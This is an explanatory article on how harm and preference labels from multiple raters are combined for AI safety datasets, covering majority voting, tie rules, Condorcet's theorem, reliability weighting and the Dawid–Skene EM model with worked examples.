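# Majority voting and annotator-reliability models for aggregating harm and preference labels

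## What is being aggregated, and why raters disagree

Companies and researchers who build conversational AI systems rely on people to judge whether a response is harmful, or which of two responses to the same request is better. Any one person can make a mistake or hold an unusual view, so the organisers often put the same question to several people and combine their answers into one, a step called aggregation. The people are raters (many papers say "annotators" or "workers"), the thing they judge is an item, and each answer is a label.

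Aggregation methods fall into two main families. Majority voting gives each item the label that most of its raters chose, counting every rater equally. Reliability models, of which Dawid–Skene and MACE are the best known, use the pattern of agreement across many items to estimate how often each rater errs, and give error-prone raters less weight.

Publications report majority voting far more often than annotator-reliability models. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of those that had to combine several labels into one, 34% reported majority voting and 46% did not make their method clear. Two used Dawid–Skene, and one used MACE, but only to filter out careless raters. The sample ends in late 2022, so these figures are a few years old.

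### A harm task and a preference task

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a harm-labelling task in which people first tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, in conversations of at most five turns. Raters then answered a list of questions about the chatbot's last response, including whether it could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, incited hatred, was misinformation, or promoted a brand or a celebrity. They could answer "No", "Yes" or "Unsure", and a single "Yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who objected only to a product endorsement therefore gave the same overall label as one who found instructions for hurting somebody.

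*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler form, in which IBM's raters labelled the user's prompt and the response separately as "safe" or "unsafe". In one example of a harmful exchange, a user wants to put sand down someone's pants. The response explains how to do it discreetly, then ends by saying that this is disrespectful and not recommended. Under the guidelines, a response is unsafe if it falls into one of six categories (bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour). The guidelines also leave a good deal to the rater's judgement, since a response counts as unsafe if it is "unsafe by common-sense" and an AI model should not generate it.

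MultiPref, a collection of preference labels, includes the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One response opens with a statement that physical discipline is not acceptable, while the other opens with a list of acceptable ways. Four raters compared each pair of responses in the collection, chose the better one or declared a tie, and marked whether the difference was slight or significant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed these labels together with those from HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The preference label in HelpSteer2 is the difference between a rater's scores for the two responses.

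### The table of raters and items

Both tasks produce the same kind of record, a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Here is an invented one for the harm task:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | harmful | safe | | safe | |
| Rater B | harmful | | safe | | safe |
| Rater C | | safe | safe | safe | |
| Rater D | safe | | harmful | | safe |
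| Rater E | | safe | | harmful | safe |

In a preference task the cells would hold "first" and "second" instead, and the rest would stay as it is.

Gaps are normal because labels cost money and few projects can afford to have everyone judge everything. The larger of the two DICES datasets has 990 conversations and 173 raters, each of whom saw only a subset, so more than half of its cells are empty. The smaller one is a rare full table, in which 123 raters all judged the same 350 conversations. Even the larger set has more raters per conversation than usual, since Aroyo and colleagues put the usual number at three to five. Preference data can be thinner still. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in the data used to shape chatbots after their initial training, major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or come with a single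 consensus label. With one rater per item, there is nothing to aggregate and no way to see whether a second rater would have disagreed.

### What the single label is for

One use of aggregated labels is to train a safety classifier, a model that flags unsafe prompts or responses. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had 12 raters label conversations. Each conversation received at least three labels, and agreement was about 74%. The majority vote decided whether a conversation was labeled "safe" or "unsafe". For unsafe conversations, three language models then voted on whether the response itself was unsafe, because the chatbot might have refused a bad request. Ghosh and colleagues trained the classifier on the winning labels.

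Aggregated labels are also used to score benchmarks. For *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built a test set of 1,725 prompt–response pairs, each labelled by three raters. They treated the majority label as correct and dropped items on which no two raters agreed, which was possible because raters could answer "unsure". Agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also ran GPT-4 over the items and inspected mismatches by hand, but a classifier that agrees with an outvoted rater will still usually be marked wrong. Other benchmarks test the chatbots themselves. For *DisaBench* (2026), an evaluation of disability-related harms in language models, two raters judged each of 525 prompt–response pairs and disagreed on 143 (27.2%). Each disputed pair was then adjudicated and given a single label,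 which was used to calculate the model's harm rate.

Preference labels are mostly used to build a reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in four steps. Raters rank possible outputs. If several raters ranked the same output, the developers aggregate the rankings. They then use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Majority choice is the standard aggregation method, according to Zhang and colleagues. It gives the same result for a pair that split its raters three to two as for a pair on which all five agreed.

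### Four sources of disagreement

Some labels have nothing to do with the item. A rater who wants to finish quickly can click "No" through 350 conversations without reading one. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their smaller dataset for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label on every conversation. This is usually called spam, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that some authors describe spammers as clicking at random and others as repeating a fixed pattern. Inattention can also produce such labels. Researchers interviewed about their labelling projects for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) blamed fatigue and shortcuts more readily than cheating.

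Attentive raters can also be wrong, for example because they lack subject knowledge or misunderstand the guidelines. One HelpSteer2 response gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, as an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group of integers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics may well prefer that response for its confident explanation. The IBM form has eight categories, but only the first six make a response unsafe, and the seventh is "AI Refusal". A rater who thinks all eight are harms will mark a polite refusal "unsafe".

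Raters also disagree because some items support more than one reading. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to database software, one chatbot response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are fair answers to an underspecified request. Harm labels have the same problem. Padhi and colleagues list a question about how to figure out a phone's PIN code as a harmful prompt. It is unclear whose phone it is, so a rater who pictures a thief will agree with that label, while a rater who pictures someone locked out of her own phone will not.

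Finally, raters may fully understand the item and the question but judge by different standards. This is value disagreement. A contested item is one on which groups of attentive raters hold opposite judgments. The pet prompt is a fairly clear example, since two raters can agree on what each response contains and still differ over whether anyone should physically discipline an animal. Differences in taste, such as preferring short or thorough answers, are a mild form of value disagreement. Raters with those two preferences might choose differently between the 356-word and 53-word responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

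Other papers classify the sources of disagreement differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes only noise (lapses of attention, unclear guidelines) from signal (personal beliefs and experience). Harvey and colleagues list five sources. They group spam and honest slips as "error" and separate gaps in the instructions from gaps in the item. They also add "identity", which covers problems with who gave the label, as when an AI answers a question meant to elicit human preferences. Four categories are convenient here because aggregation has a different effect in each case. Outvoting a spammer or a mistaken rater improves the label, but outvoting someone who read an ambiguous request differently discards a legitimate reading. On a question of values, voting settles the dispute in favor of the more common view.

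Zhang and colleagues roughly estimated how much each source contributes to disagreement over preferences. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then sorted samples of these by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. They estimated that things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements.

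The evidence for harm is less clear. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and told them to use their own values and judgment. The prompts deliberately over-represent borderline cases. Raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated raters lower ones. But such traits explained only about 2% of the variance in the ratings, or 7% once the model included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation in their design is between prompts, which limits how much traits can explain. The differences between people are therefore systematic, but a rater's demographic profile poorly predicts how that rater will label a given item.

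### Why the table does not reveal the source

In the earlier example, Rater D marked item 3 "harmful" when two others marked it "safe". If the item is a response about fasting, D could have disagreed for several reasons, and the recorded label would be the same for each. D may have clicked without reading, or wrongly believed that the fast described was medically dangerous. D may have imagined a teenager asking, where the others imagined an adult. Or D may have read everything as the others did but think that a chatbot should not help people fast.

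D's other labels provide a little more evidence, and reliability models depend on evidence of this kind. D also dissented on item 1, in the opposite direction, which could suggest random clicking. But someone relaxed about pranks and strict about diets would give the same labels. Three labels per item provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

Collecting more labels from each rater helps less than one might hope. Fleisig and colleagues tested several filters, including MACE, on the full DICES table, where they knew which 19 raters the organisers had flagged. Most flagged raters had label patterns similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out were unusually uniform, whereas many methods expect spam to be random, and the filters often removed dissenters instead. A uniform spammer can go undetected because just over 60% of the ratings kept in that dataset were "safe",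 so someone who always answers "safe" without reading anything will match a randomly chosen rater about six times in ten.

Better evidence has to come from outside the table. One kind is timing, which the DICES organisers used. Another comes from giving a rater the same item again some weeks later, because someone clicking at random will often change their answer, while someone with a settled view usually won't. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check. Repeating items still can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a conviction, because someone who has misread the guidelines can be just as consistent as someone with a firm view.

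Reading the items does not fully settle why raters disagree, either. In *Diverging Preferences*, three authors independently assigned causes to the same disagreements and agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. On the smaller DICES set, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations, and in most of those the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". The crowd may have missed real dangers, or the experts, who also write the rating guidelines, may apply a stricter standard than the public does. Aroyo and colleagues write that distinguishing sincere differences of belief from rater error needs more work.

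The sources of disagreement overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, describes how different groups of people can read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, so that ambiguity and group identity together produce the disagreement. Misdiagnosing the cause can also cost raters their pay. Harvey and colleagues report earlier research on managers who treated low agreement as rater error and declined to pay large numbers of people, when the task was more likely at fault.

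Whether a dissenting label is an error to discount or a judgment to keep depends partly on what the raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have some authority because they represent the public. If D's job was to apply a company's written policy on diet advice, D can be wrong about item 3. But if the company recruited D as part of a representative sample of the public to help decide what the policy should be, there may be nothing for D to be wrong about, provided that D read the response.

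## How majority voting works, and when it is right

A project can take a majority vote without deciding why Rater D dissented. Item 3 had two votes for "safe" and D's one vote for "harmful", so it goes into the dataset as safe, regardless of D's record on other items.

Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, write majority voting with two labels as a sum. They code one label as 1 and the other as 0, add up the n votes on an item, and label the item 1 if the total is at least n/2. A tie therefore produces a 1, so if 1 stands for "harmful", every evenly split item is labeled harmful.

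How ties are handled can matter a lot when the panel has an even number of raters. Suppose four raters each judge correctly 70% of the time, on harmful and safe items alike. They will tie on 26% of items. If ties count as harmful, 92% of harmful items get the right label but only 65% of safe ones do. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives 78% for both, exactly what three raters would achieve, so the fourth rater adds no accuracy. According to Klie and colleagues, the usual options are to discard items without a majority or to ask one more person, often an expert.

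### More labels, other thresholds, and scales

When annotators choose among three or more labels, the winner may have less than half of the votes. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a paper on disagreement in content moderation, calls this a relative majority. An absolute majority has between half and about two thirds of the votes, and a qualified majority has more than that but is not unanimous.

A relative majority can label an item "safe" even when most raters found it harmful. Suppose two of five raters choose "safe", and the other three choose violence, hate and sexual content respectively. "Safe" wins with two votes because the harm votes are split. Voting on safe or unsafe first and assigning categories afterwards avoids this problem. Ghosh and colleagues did this with their three language models, and gave each response voted unsafe every harm category that any of the models had named.

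Ghosh and colleagues also let their human raters choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous content, and they note that a system's designers can treat this label strictly, as unsafe, or permissively, as safe. If three raters choose "safe", "Needs Caution" and "unsafe", the designers' choice determines the majority. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which is about detecting unsafe reasoning in models that handle images and text, three models voted among three labels. The researchers excluded one-vote-each ties when measuring how consistent the votes were, which will have made the voting look more consistent than it was.

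A project can also ask for more or fewer votes than a majority. Here is what happens with five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time:

| Votes needed to call an item harmful | Harmful items labelled harmful | Safe items labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any rater) | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| 3 (majority) | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 16.8% | 0.2% |

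Flagging an item if any rater objects catches nearly all the harm but also flags most of the safe items. Requiring every rater to object has the opposite problem, because it misses many harmful items. Some builders of safety datasets lean towards catching harm. For *PolyGuard* (2025), a moderation tool covering 17 languages, a panel of classifiers and language models assigned the harm categories, and the combined labels "tend to maximize recall", the share of real violations that the labels catch.

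When raters give scores, the organisers can average them and set a cut-off. Suppose five people rate an item's harmfulness from 0 to 100 and the cut-off is 50. Scores of 40, 40, 40, 100 and 100 average 64, so the item counts as harmful even though three of the five raters scored it below 50. Averaging gives strong judgments extra weight, which is useful if a score of 100 reflects a more serious harm but a problem if some people just use the ends of the scale more.

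### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, an odd number of jurors vote on it independently, and each juror is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single juror, and adding jurors lowers its accuracy further.

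The calculation for five raters is short. The majority is right if exactly three, four or five of them are right, and there are ten ways to pick the three, five ways to pick the four and one way to pick all five. With p = 0.7:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

With p = 0.4 the same sum comes to 0.317. Other panel sizes give:

| Raters | Majority right if p = 0.7 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
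|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.174 |

The gains from adding raters shrink quickly. Going from one rater to three adds about eight percentage points, and going from three to five adds about five, so a team with a fixed budget may prefer to label more items with fewer raters on each.

Majority voting can be less accurate when raters' errors are not independent, even if each rater's overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose each rater is right with probability 0.8 on three quarters of the items, but only 0.4 on the rest because something misleads people, such as a confident answer to a maths question that few raters understand. Each rater's average accuracy is 0.7, but a majority of five is right only 78.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if their errors were independent. Past a certain point, adding raters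 lowers accuracy in this example, because a very large panel would get nearly all the easy items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for an accuracy of about 75%.

This is a particular worry when the voters are language models, because models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes. For *ProGuard* (2025), a safety classifier for text and images, three models labelled each sample and the majority decided. The researchers took the models' agreement, around 0.7 on Fleiss' kappa, as a sign that the voting worked well, but three models with the same blind spot would also agree. Human judgments matched the voted labels in over 90% of 300 randomly chosen samples, which is better evidence. *GuardTrace-VL* checked for independence by measuring how similar the models' outputs were. That is a weak check on its own, since two models can word their answers differently and still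 make the same mistake.

### The panel as a poll

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has a right answer. A question of values may not have one, and in that case a majority vote among annotators is a very small opinion poll.

Suppose everyone in a population has read an item carefully and 40% find it harmful. A project draws five people at random and takes the majority label. The probability that this label is "harmful" is 0.317, the same as before, although p = 0.4 is now the share of people who hold a view instead of the chance of being correct. The label therefore depends partly on who was drawn. If two projects each drew their own panel of five, they would give this item different labels 43% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake.

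A unanimous panel does not show that the population agrees, either. If 60% of the population would call an item safe and 40% would call it harmful, a panel of three raters, a common number, would unanimously call it safe 22% of the time and harmful 6% of the time. The item would therefore look uncontroversial more than a quarter of the time.

With a larger panel, the result depends less on which raters happen to be chosen. With 101 raters, the chance that the item is labeled harmful is only about 2%. But a large panel recovers the majority's opinion, so the 40% who object are outvoted almost every time. Lowering the threshold so that any one of five raters can flag an item gets this item labeled harmful 92% of the time, but an item that only one person in ten finds harmful is still labeled harmful 41% of the time.

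A majority vote can also reflect only the views of people in the annotator pool, however many votes each item gets. Twelve people labelled the conversations in Aegis 2.0, so a majority there reflects the views of some of those twelve. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used about 70 college-educated workers to label the BeaverTails safety dataset, and they acknowledge that the workers' similar cultural backgrounds could narrow the range of preferences in the data.

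### The best weights when accuracies are known

If there is a right answer and some raters find it more often than others, equal votes waste information. How much should each vote count? Suppose that rater i is right with probability pᵢ on harmful and safe items alike, that raters err independently, and that harmful and safe items are equally common. If rater i says "harmful", the odds that the item really is harmful are multiplied by pᵢ/(1−pᵢ). If rater i says "safe", those odds are divided by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

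log-odds of "harmful" = (sum of ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) over raters who said "harmful") − (the same sum over raters who said "safe")

The most probable label is "harmful" if the total is positive and "safe" if it is negative. This is still a vote, but one in which each rater's vote counts ln(p/(1−p)):

| Rater's accuracy | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
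| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 |

A rater who guesses gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since the opposite of their label is useful evidence. It takes six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh one with an accuracy of 0.9. On a panel with one 0.9 rater and four 0.6 raters, the best policy is to follow the 0.9 rater and ignore the others, which gives the right label 90% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right only 79% of the time.

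If all raters are equally accurate, and better than chance, their weights are equal and the weighted vote is a majority vote. Equal weights are correct only in this case, although moderate differences in accuracy often don't change the winner. With three raters whose accuracies are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, any two outweigh the third, so weighting would never change a label.

Giving every vote equal weight loses more accuracy as the number of guessers grows. Gao and Zhou analyse a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses at random. In a crowd of n people, the guesses typically give one side a lead of about √n votes instead of cancelling out. If there are also about √n experts, a majority vote in a large crowd is wrong on roughly 16% of items. If the number of experts grows more slowly than √n, the majority's accuracy falls towards that of a coin toss as the crowd grows.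 Someone who knew who the experts were could label every item correctly.

Ordinary majority voting also assumes that both labels are equally likely before anyone votes. If only 10% of items are harmful, the log-odds that an item is harmful start at ln(1/9), or −2.20. Three votes for "harmful" against two for "safe", from raters with an accuracy of 0.7, add only 0.85, which leaves about a 21% chance that the item is harmful. "Harmful" becomes the better guess only if at least four of the five raters vote for it.

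The threshold shifts in the same way when one kind of error is worse than the other. If both labels are again equally common, one "harmful" vote against four "safe" votes leaves odds of about 1 to 13 that the item is harmful. Flagging it makes sense only if missing a harmful item is at least 13 times as bad as flagging a safe one, which may well be true for some subjects.

### What dataset builders do

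In the survey by Klie and colleagues, manual curation came second to majority voting, with 29 publications against 68. In manual curation a skilled annotator, often an expert, settles each label by hand. In 8% of cases the publication reported majority voting with extra raters or experts to break ties. One publication mentioned trying a probabilistic method and getting better results from majority voting. (Klie labelled all the publications alone, so the survey itself had no votes to combine.)

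Safety datasets built since then often combine human votes with labels from language models. Rao and colleagues labeled the WildGuard test set by human vote but used GPT-4 to label much of the training data. To check GPT-4's labels, they collected human votes on 500 items. GPT-4 matched the voted label on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. The test set's human raters also agreed least on harmful responses, so some of the mismatches in that category may reflect unreliable majority labels.

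Some datasets have several labels per item but don't combine them into one. The first release of BeaverTails had one rater for each question-answer pair. The second had 3.34 on average, and Ji and colleagues count 333,963 labelled entries for 99,734 unique pairs, which suggests that each rater's label has its own entry. A classifier's training data may therefore include the same answer twice with opposite labels. Raters agreed on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons.

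Preference datasets that use scores tend to have more elaborate rules. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three raters per response and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. They kept the three raters who agreed most and later dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which large differences remained. Their vendor also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others, in effect giving those raters a weight of zero. These steps removed about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a weighted kappa, partly because the guidelines became clearer and partly because so much disagreement had been removed. Wang and colleagues recognise that some of the disagreement may have come from individual preferences rather than misunderstanding.

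*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor dataset. Three to five raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team removed pairs for which any rater found neither response valid, kept the three scores closest to each other, and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than 2. They then averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

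In practice, this averaging is close to a unanimity rule. Since the scale has no zero, two raters who prefer different responses must be at least 2 points apart, so the only split that survives the filter is between −1 and +1. Three such scores average plus or minus one third, which rounds to 0, and the team did not train reward models on zeros. The team therefore trained reward models only on pairs for which all three remaining raters chose the same response. In a panel of five, however, those three may be the majority in a three-to-two vote. For example, scores of +1, +1, +1, −3 and −3 become +1, which discards two strong preferences for the other response.

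### Why the rule persists

Klie and colleagues point out that majority voting is easy to implement and hard to beat by much. It is also easy to explain. If a developer asks why a test item counts as unsafe, the answer is that two out of three raters said so, and anyone with the individual votes can check. The label depends only on the votes on that item, whereas under a reliability model it can also depend on how the same raters labelled other items. Some people also defend majority rule as a fair procedure, whether or not it is accurate.

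Majority voting has no parameters to fit and doesn't require knowing which rater gave which label. A reliability model needs the raters' identities and enough overlap between raters to compare them. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, and Wang and colleagues note that groups of them rarely labelled the same samples.

Majority voting can be more accurate than a more sophisticated model if that model makes a false assumption. Gao and Zhou give an example with two kinds of item and two equally large groups of raters. Each group is right 80% of the time on its own kind and guesses on the other. One group might know medicine, for instance, and the other extremist slang. If medical items are far more common, a model that estimates a single accuracy for each rater will rate the medical group as reliable and the slang group as mostly guessing. It will then put most of its weight on the medical group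 for every item, including the slang items, on which that group is only guessing. A majority vote still counts both groups equally, and its error rate falls exponentially as the number of raters grows, while the model's does not.

The log-odds weights require annotator accuracies, which a project seldom knows. It can measure them by including control questions with known answers, but in the survey by Klie and colleagues, only 9% of the publications with human annotation reported doing so. The alternative is to estimate the accuracies from the votes themselves.

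## How the Dawid–Skene model estimates each rater's errors

Estimating raters' accuracies from their votes alone looks circular. A project could count each rater's mistakes if it had the true labels, and it could work out the most probable labels if it knew how often each rater was mistaken, but it has only the votes.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate clinicians' error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patient's "true" response. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe and reanalyse the original data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had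 seven ratings but no known correct rating.

### The model

The model describes how a table of labels could arise. Each item has a latent true label, a single correct answer that nobody observes. The prevalences are the shares of items with each true label, such as 30% harmful and 70% safe. Each rater then answers according to a personal confusion matrix, which gives the probability of every possible answer for each true label. Here is one for a rater who is slow to call anything harmful:

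| True label | Answers "harmful" | Answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With two labels, two numbers determine the whole matrix. This rater's sensitivity, the probability of calling a harmful item harmful, is 0.60, and the specificity, the probability of calling a safe item safe, is 0.95. A second rater who calls items harmful more readily might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. If harmful and safe items were equally common, both raters would be right 77.5% of the time. But a "harmful" label from the first rater multiplies the odds of harm by 0.60/0.05, or 12, while one from the second multiplies them by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The weight of a vote therefore depends on both the rater and the label they chose.

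Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to a second dataset in which raters differ in this way. Five dentists judged from X-rays whether teeth had cavities. The first four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. All five agreed that the tooth was healthy in 1,880 cases, and in another 789 only the fifth dentist reported a cavity.

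The model also assumes that raters answer independently once the true label is fixed. If an item is harmful, rater C is no more likely to miss it when rater B has missed it. The model also assumes that all harmful items are equally hard, so a given rater has the same chance of missing each one. Both assumptions are doubtful even for the anaesthetists. The model counts the first anaesthetist's three readings of a form as three independent pieces of evidence, although someone who misjudges a patient once may well do so again on a later reading. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) review later models, such as GLAD, that add a difficulty for each item but have more parameters to estimate.

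In symbols, let πₖ be the prevalence of label k, and let θⱼ(k, l) be the probability that rater j answers l when the true label is k. Write yᵢⱼ for rater j's answer on item i. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed table under given prevalences and confusion matrices, is:

likelihood = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

To calculate the likelihood for one item, multiply the prevalence of each possible true label by the probabilities of all the item's answers given that label, then add up the results. The likelihood for the full dataset is the product of these sums across items. Raters who skipped an item add no factor to its likelihood, so the formula can still be written for a typical harm dataset with missing answers. Dawid and Skene looked for the prevalences and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

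### The EM algorithm

There is no direct formula for that maximum, so the model uses expectation-maximization (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) had described two years earlier. EM repeatedly estimates the hidden data. In one of their examples, an observed count of 125 is the sum of two counts that nobody recorded separately. The algorithm splits the 125 using its current estimate of the model's parameter, re-estimates the parameter as though the split were real data, and repeats.

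For harm labels, the hidden data are the true labels. The usual procedure starts by giving each item a probability of harm equal to its share of "harmful" votes, so an item with two such votes out of three starts at 0.67. It then alternates between two steps:

1. The M-step re-estimates the prevalences and confusion matrices by counting, with the current probabilities standing in for true labels.
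2. The E-step uses those estimates to recompute each item's label probabilities.

The E-step is Bayes' theorem. If qᵢ(k) is the probability that item i has true label k, then:

qᵢ(k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

Suppose the current prevalence of harm is 0.3. Rater A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, while B and C have 0.6 for both. On some item A answers "harmful", and B and C answer "safe". If the item is harmful, A is right and the other two are wrong, and if it is safe, the reverse holds:

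- weight for harmful: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432
- weight for safe: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0252

The probability of harm is 0.0432/(0.0432 + 0.0252), or 0.63. A majority vote would have labelled the item safe, and the model labels it harmful on the strength of one good rater. (The sum of the two weights, 0.0684, is this item's factor in the likelihood.)

Small changes in the estimates would reverse this result. The probability of harm would fall to 0.41 if B and C had accuracies of 0.7 instead of 0.6, or to 0.31 if their accuracies stayed the same but the prevalence of harm were 0.1. A project therefore needs fairly precise estimates if it uses them to overturn majority votes.

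The M-step is easier to follow on a small table. Suppose A, B and C have each labelled the same ten items, grouped here by their pattern of answers:

| Number of items | A | B | C | Starting probability of harm | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | harmful | harmful | safe | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | harmful | safe | harmful | 0.67 | 0.87 |
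| 1 | safe | harmful | safe | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1 | safe | safe | harmful | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An item with a starting probability of 0.67 counts as two thirds of a harmful item and one third of a safe one. The ten items therefore contain 2 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 4 harmful items and 6 safe ones, and the new prevalence of harm is 0.4.

A answered "harmful" on the first four items, which between them hold 3.33 of the 4 harmful items. A's sensitivity is therefore 3.33/4, or 0.83. The items that A called safe hold 5.33 of the 6 safe items, for a specificity of 0.89. B and C each caught 3 of the 4 harmful items and cleared 5 of the 6 safe ones, which gives both a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.83. The general formula does the same counting:

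θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that rater j labelled l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items that rater j labelled)

The E-step uses these numbers to compute the last column. The probabilities for items with two-to-one votes have moved from 0.67 to 0.87 and from 0.33 to 0.14, because A voted with the majority on all of them and now has more weight. This raises A's estimated accuracy in the next round, which moves the probabilities further.

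No round can lower the likelihood, so the process eventually settles. Implementations differ on when to stop. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) stops when the prevalences change by less than 0.0001 between rounds. It does not use changes in the raters' error rates, because fluctuations in those rates could end the run too early.

In the ten-item table, the process settles on a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 1 for A, so the final labels match A's, each with probability 1 or 0. A was never outvoted, but ten items are very weak evidence that a rater never makes mistakes.

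### One accuracy per rater

The simpler one-coin model gives each rater a single accuracy p, as if one biased coin decided whether each answer was right. With more than two labels, it divides a rater's errors evenly among the wrong labels. For 100 raters and two labels, the full model has 201 numbers to estimate and the one-coin model has 101.

*Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) gives the EM steps for this version. A rater's new accuracy is the average current probability of the labels they chose. In the ten-item table, the first round gives A an accuracy of (3.33 + 5.33)/10, or 0.87, and gives B and C 0.80 each. With two labels, the E-step is the log-odds vote described earlier, except that the accuracies and starting odds are now estimates.

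The one-coin version also shows why the procedure isn't as circular as it looks. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p_A p_B + (1−p_A)(1−p_B). If a_AB stands for this agreement rate, a little algebra gives:

2a_AB − 1 = (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1)

If A and B agree on 74% of a large set of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p_A − 1)² = 0.64, where p_A is A's accuracy, so p_A is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, and it requires no known answers. A gets the highest score because B and C each agree with A more often than with each other.

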